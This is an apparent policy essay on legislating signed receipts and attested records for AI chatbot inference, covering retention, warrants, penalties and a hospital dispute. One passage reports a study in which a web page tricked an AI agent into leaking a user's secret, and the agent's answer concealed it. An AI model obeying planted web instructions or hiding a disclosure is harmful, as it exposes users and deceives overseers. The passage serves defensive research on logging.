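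## What a law on attested inference records would need to specify

The tree nursery could use its receipt in court, but only because the AI company had chosen to issue one. Few people have proposed requiring companies to issue receipts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in American states in 2026. According to the forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), their subjects include telling users that they are talking to a machine, offering crisis helplines and limiting what companies do with data. If any of these bills requires a company to sign its responses or attest its servers, that requirement has received little attention.

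Some proposals deal with part of the problem. *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) describes a federal bill that would require such content to carry a machine-readable record of which system made it and when. The company would supply both facts, so users would still have to trust the company. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law drafted for three advocacy groups, lets users download any logs of their chats that a company has kept, but doesn't require the company to keep or sign them.

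Researchers have gone further, though not in draft laws. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes attesting the model and the rules that shape its output, and having independent reviewers check them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) suggests that future legislation endorse safety tests run inside TEEs, so a regulator could rely on the results without seeing the model.

### What the large companies could already supply

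Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on inference by how soon a regulator could require them. The ratings were "currently deployable", "near-term" (two to three years), "requires R&D" (five to ten years) and "speculative". When in doubt, Ansari chose the more pessimistic rating. Ansari used evidence from academic papers and the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services. A second person re-rated seven of the 20, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

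Fifteen mechanisms rated "currently deployable", which means only that a major company already sells the underlying technology. The ones closest to attested records did worse:

| Mechanism | Rating | What the four companies offered in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing of tool calls and reasoning | currently deployable | Anthropic and Google protect data that their own systems later check |
| Inference in an attested TEE | near-term | Google and Amazon rent out protected machines, but no company offered attestation through its model interface |
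| Certificate for each output | requires R&D | nothing |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | requires R&D | nothing |

The top row looks better than it is because its main examples are fields that outsiders cannot check, such as the signature on Claude's thinking blocks. Ansari acknowledges that evidence anyone could verify would be stronger and that no company has deployed it. The second rater was also more cautious about this mechanism. A law that required only "cryptographic signing" might therefore produce signatures that only the provider can verify.

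The rating for TEEs already looks dated because OpenAI began its private inference pilot in November. The rating for proofs has held up better because even FlashProve is still a research prototype.

Ansari also tested the 20 mechanisms against 12 kinds of adversary. Thirteen were adequate against a user with few resources, but none was adequate against a state that runs its own servers. A law is therefore likely to work mainly on companies that want to stay in business where it applies.

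### Which services and data to cover

Winters and colleagues want to protect all users of all chatbots, because chatbots have harmed adults as well as children. Their definition covers systems that simulate conversation, so it would probably not cover a program that only scores loan applications. A law could instead follow the EU's list of high-risk uses. The best argument for a narrow law is that every record reduces privacy, which is easier to justify for medical advice than for a recipe. The digital-rights group EFF wants legislation that minimises what AI companies collect and keep.

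The law would also need to specify whether it covers a company's internal use of its own models. The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, a bill on AI-generated media, exempts material made solely for internal research and development and not intended for release. That exemption is sensible for a label meant to inform the public, but in a law on safety records it could hide a company's most capable models from the auditor.

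The law must also specify whether "inference data" includes times, account names and token counts. Customers need this information to check a bill, but it can reveal a lot even when nobody can read the conversation.

### Which claim to prove

Different people need different claims proved, and the cost varies widely.

| Claim | Who needs it most | Least demanding adequate proof |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange | a user in a dispute | a signed receipt |
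| The model | a customer who paid for a better one | attested hardware, or recomputation by an auditor |
| The code | anyone relying on a filter or a deletion rule | attestation of code that outsiders have read |
| Confidentiality | a hospital or law firm | private inference |
| Completeness | a regulator | a witnessed log, with planted requests as a check |

Chueayen argues for small receipts because independent programs can check them more easily. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* would require much more of the provider, which would also have to commit to its steering rules, filters and sampling settings and log every change to them. This is because a provider can steer word choice while the model runs, perhaps towards a sponsor's product, without changing the weights.

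The largest companies don't yet sell all five proofs, so it seems more workable to require only a receipt from every service the law covers, and to add the other proofs where the text is sensitive or a regulator has to judge the whole service.

### Who signs and who checks

A provider that signs with its own key can start quickly and cheaply, but it is vouching for itself. With hardware attestation, the chip maker vouches for part of the record, but someone still has to decide which chips and programs are acceptable. Ansari concludes that industry self-regulation can't settle this, because the companies setting the standard would also be the ones inspected. He sees more promise in an authority shared by several countries, which could make one country's attestations useful in another. He also points to aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate bodies.

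*Attestable Audits* proposes that AI developers pay for the protected hardware, and thus for much of the audit, because regulators are short of money. That could work if the regulator chose the tests and anyone could check the signed result.

The law would also need to bar routers and app makers from dropping the receipt when they pass a response from the provider to the user. The AI Labeling Act would similarly bar online platforms from removing or tampering with a label.

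### What to keep, and for how long

At one extreme, the law would require the company to keep every conversation in full. The CHATBOT Act, a federal bill on teenagers' use of chatbots, leans toward this approach. Its sponsors argue in the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) that parents need tools to monitor and understand how their children use chatbots, and that prolonged conversations can lead to unsafe behaviour. At the other extreme, the company would keep nothing and the user would hold the only copy, which suits someone who fears the company or the police more than losing that copy.

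In between, the company could keep hashes for years and text for days. An AIR receipt is usually smaller than a kilobyte, so a million requests a day would add up to at most

1,000,000 × 1 kilobyte × 365 = 365 gigabytes a year

which fits on one ordinary disk. The hashes should last at least as long as users can sue. Winters and colleagues set no minimum period and a maximum of ten years for chat logs, a surprisingly generous limit from privacy advocates, considering that Anthropic normally deletes text from its most capable models after 30 days.

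### Who may read the text

Stanford CIS (2026), an internet-law centre, argues that the Stored Communications Act already requires a warrant for prompts and responses. Winters and colleagues propose a stricter law that would allow government access only under the standard for wiretaps.

Neither rule fully deals with reverse searches, in which police start from words or a place and ask a company for everyone who matches. Stanford CIS cites the law professor Paul Ohm, who expects such searches to spread to chatbots. EFF argues that bulk orders often fail the constitutional requirement to describe exactly what investigators want. A new law could ban requests that don't name an account.

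The law would need a separate rule for civil lawsuits. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB2410* would allow a person's communication with AI to count as privileged. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* explains that such a law would have to settle which conversations qualify, who can waive the protection, and what happens in cases of fraud or imminent danger. It also notes that a company that mines chats for advertising can hardly claim they are too confidential for a judge to see.

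The hardest choice is whether the law should require providers to be able to decrypt requests and responses. The argument for requiring it is that encryption could otherwise keep relevant evidence from courts and investigators, even with a valid warrant. But the International Center for Law & Economics points out that a company generally can't be ordered to hand over what it cannot access, which protects users without any new legal privilege. A duty to decrypt would effectively ban private inference as described above. Every system would need a way to extract text, and intruders could look for it too.

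*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called CORDE. Text can leave the TEE only after the program has recorded the exact content, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read, and the log has confirmed the entry. In a demonstration, a web page tricked an AI agent into sending out a user's secret, and the log showed the disclosure even though the agent's answer didn't mention it. Logging made the agent 0.44% slower on a set of tasks that rely heavily on outside services.

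CORDE doesn't prevent bad disclosures, and it helps only users who read the log. The log also holds a copy of everything disclosed, so it needs as much protection as the conversations. A law that adopted this design would have to specify whether a secret court order could delay a log entry. To allow delays, the attested program would need a built-in way to bypass the log.

### What users receive and can contest

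Winters and colleagues propose letting users download the whole exchange and forbidding companies from punishing anyone who does. The CHATBOT Act is narrower, granting a copy of personal data "collected from the user or submitted by the user" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). That wording might exclude the chatbot's replies, which are what matter in most disputes.

The receipt has to reach the person who relied on the answer. A hospital patient is usually not a customer of the company that runs the model, so a law that required providers to give receipts only to customers would leave the patient without one. Users also need an office that takes complaints when a receipt is missing or names the wrong model, and that office needs the power to inspect the provider's log.

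### Withdrawing broken keys, chips and algorithms

Existing designs handle key withdrawal poorly. Chueayen leaves it to other mechanisms, and the audit-record prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) has no procedure for it.

A statute could name the permitted algorithms. This would give courts certainty, but amending the statute might take years. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December show how quickly such a list can become outdated. Letting a regulator maintain the list would make updates faster, and Winters and colleagues already give an attorney general similar powers to update other rules. Including the format version in each receipt can also help. Under Chueayen's rules, a program that doesn't support that version must reject the receipt.

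A withdrawal notice should give the date the key became unsafe as well as the date somebody noticed. If a thief stole a key on 1 May and the company found out on 1 September, receipts that outsiders had logged before 1 May would still be reliable, but those logged between the two dates would need other evidence. If the problem is a flawed processor rather than a stolen key, rejecting that processor model overnight might shut down a hospital's service. A short grace period could be reasonable for receipts, but it is harder to defend for private text that an attacker could be reading in the meantime.

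### The penalty for a false attestation

Suppose a provider saves an amount *g* on each response by using a cheaper model, and the chance that anyone proves it is *p*. Cheating pays unless the fine per response is more than *g* ÷ *p*. If the saving is one cent and the chance is one in a thousand, that comes to

$0.01 ÷ 0.001 = $10

Better detection allows smaller fines. Winters and colleagues set damages for privacy violations at $5,000 each or the actual loss, whichever is greater. If a law on receipts applied the $5,000 figure to each faulty receipt, a software bug that put the wrong version name on a million receipts would lead to $5 billion in damages.

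A fairer law would distinguish lies from accidents. Winters and colleagues reserve punitive damages for reckless and knowing violations. A provider that sells model Y as model X belongs in that category. A provider that never sets an administrator password is careless, and one whose chips have a flaw nobody knew about may have done nothing wrong, provided it tells its customers promptly.

A poorly drafted law could also punish providers for true statements. The model bill forbids chatbot providers from claiming that a user's chat log is confidential. The clause is meant to stop chatbots from posing as doctors or lawyers, but read literally, it would prevent a private inference service from telling users what its attestation shows.

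### Whether mandatory records protect users or expose them

Supporters of mandatory records point out that one side in a dispute often holds the only record. Chueayen observes that the party being questioned often produced the log. Signed receipts would fix this, but the large companies have shown little interest in issuing them voluntarily, so there is a strong case for requiring them by law, at least to address altered transcripts.

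Inference receipts are less useful against other kinds of misuse. Every request stolen in the Dragos experiment could have had a valid receipt, and receipts contain no information about training. CORDE's log would reveal more, but only about data that leaves through the attested program.

Opponents worry about what happens to records once they exist. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* points out that once a company stores a conversation, the company may report it to the police, a government may demand it, an opponent in court may use it, and a thief may steal it. Berenji warns in *California's companion chatbot law may be creating discoverable records in family law* that even platforms covered by a law meant to protect users keep chats by default, and that those chats may surface in divorce cases. Tech Policy Press' *For Survivors Using Chatbots, Delete Doesn't Always Mean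 Deleted* describes abuse survivors who ask chatbots about restraining orders and shelters. The preservation order against OpenAI also covered such questions.

Supporters can answer that a law could restrict access to the records, but opponents have good reason to doubt that the restrictions would hold. EFF says the court issued that order based on an unsupported assertion that people who delete chats are probably hiding copyright infringement. Legal limits on access would also do little to stop someone from stealing the records.

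Many services already store conversations, and adding signed hashes would give a thief or a court little more to read. This weakens the opponents' case where it assumes that a mandate would create new data. The danger is greatest where no text would otherwise remain, as with zero data retention, private inference and deleted chats. The risk therefore depends largely on whether the law makes anybody keep readable text, which a duty to issue receipts need not do. The CHATBOT Act would require companies to offer parents a "full record" of a teenager's conversations, according to EFF. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that this imposes a single approach on all parents. The requirement would also give companies a reason to keep text they might otherwise delete.

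### Whether hashes and user-held keys avoid the danger

If the company stores only hashes and users keep the text under their own keys, nobody can seize conversations in bulk. A court that wanted 20 million of them would have to send orders to the users, and an intruder who copied the company's records would find nothing readable.

This arrangement gives much less protection to someone whose abusive partner knows their phone's passcode. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) relays Anthropic's point that the transcripts in the *Heppner* case came from devices agents had seized, not from the company. A partner with the passcode can also read transcripts on the phone, without a warrant.

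Hashes can make a reverse search easier, because police who know the exact wording of a question can hash it and look for a match in the log. Salting the hashes prevents this only if the company doesn't hold the salts, because a court could otherwise order it to test the question against every account. Times and account names need protection too. A log showing that someone used a divorce-advice service at two in the morning on nine nights reveals a lot about that person, even if it contains no text from the conversations.

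People also lose keys, and those who do would have no record to show if they needed one. Keeping a backup key with the provider would bring back the original danger. Keeping it with a lawyer, a relative or another company of the user's choice would be safer, though many people wouldn't bother to set this up.

### Small providers and locally run models

Signing costs very little, but inspections are expensive, and their cost hardly depends on a provider's size. If reviewing a provider's code cost $100,000 a year (also an invented figure), a company with a billion annual requests would pay a hundredth of a cent per request, while one with a million would pay ten cents. Shifting audit costs from regulators to developers, as *Attestable Audits* recommends, could favor the largest companies over smaller rivals. Small providers could share the cost by running the same open-source software, but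 they would also share its flaws, as SGLang's users did.

Locally run models can produce records too. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes certificates signed by a TPM, a small security chip found in many computers. Each certificate contains the time, the quantization level, the software version, a device identifier, and hashes of the question, the answer and the model's files. The chip protects the signing key, but software on the device supplies the hashes and could supply false ones. The identifier also lets anyone with two certificates see whether they came from the same machine.

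The law should apply to whoever gives a model's answers to someone else, wherever the model runs. It could safely exempt people who run a model on a laptop for private use, because they have no one else's claims to verify. It should cover a hospital that runs an open model on its own machines, because patients depend on the answers just as much as if the hospital had rented the model. Enforcement would be harder for a self-hosted model because, as Ansari notes, no platform monitors it.

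### A patient disputes a hospital assistant's advice

Suppose that in June a patient recovering from a knee operation tells her hospital's AI assistant that her calf is swollen. In December she sues, saying the assistant told her to rest and call on Monday, and that the delay let a blood clot reach her lungs. The hospital says the assistant told her to go to the emergency department at once. An AI company runs the model, and the hospital adds hidden instructions to each message before sending it to the company.

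Even a narrow law would cover medical advice to a patient. The dispute is about the exchange, so no proof of the model or the code is needed yet. The hospital should sign, because its software displayed the reply and could have altered what the AI company sent. These fields are enough:

| Field in the hospital's receipt | Why the dispute needs it | What it reveals without the text |
|---|---|---|
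| Salted hash of the patient's message | fixes what she asked | nothing |
| Salted hash of the reply as displayed | fixes what she was told | nothing |
| Random conversation number and position | exposes a missing message | how long the conversation was |
| Time, with proof of entry in a witnessed log | shows that the record dates from June | when somebody used the assistant |
| Hospital's name and signature | shows who stands behind the record | that it was this hospital |

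The receipt can omit the patient's name, her diagnosis and the hidden instructions. The salts are essential because an assistant may give the same few hundred replies to thousands of people, which would make the text behind an unsalted hash easy to guess. The patient's app keeps the text, the salts and the receipt. The hospital keeps a copy in her medical record, as it might for a call to a nurse, and the AI company doesn't need to keep anything.

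In December the patient shows the court her message, the reply and the salts, and an expert checks them against the receipt and the log. If the reply says "call on Monday", the hospital can't plausibly deny it. The patient can't hide a later message in which the assistant corrected itself, because the hospital can produce that message with its own receipt.

If the patient has lost the phone that held her copy of the AI's reply, the hospital has to produce its own copy, which it can't change without breaking the match with the logged hash. The hospital might claim to have lost the text. The law needs a rule for that case, because otherwise losing the record would be the hospital's best defence. It could let the court presume that the missing reply said what the patient remembers, unless the hospital proves otherwise.

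The log's witnesses see only a root hash. The court sees the two messages and perhaps the rest of the conversation, if the hospital argues that the context matters. A warrant would obtain the text from the hospital, as it would the patient's other medical records, but not from the AI company.

The record doesn't show whether the advice was negligent or whether going to hospital sooner would have prevented the clot. Dividing the blame between the hospital and the AI company would require a separate receipt, signed by the company, that covers the hidden instructions and the model's original reply. That receipt might show that the model wrote "Go to the emergency department now" and that a hospital program for shortening replies cut the sentence. If the model itself wrote "call on Monday", the hospital could ask whether it got the model it paid for, and attested evidence of the weights would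 be needed only in that case.

Under the model bill by Winters and colleagues, anyone who makes a chatbot available is liable for injuries it causes, even if they took all reasonable care. The patient would still have to prove that the advice caused her injury, but she wouldn't have to prove which of the two parties was careless.
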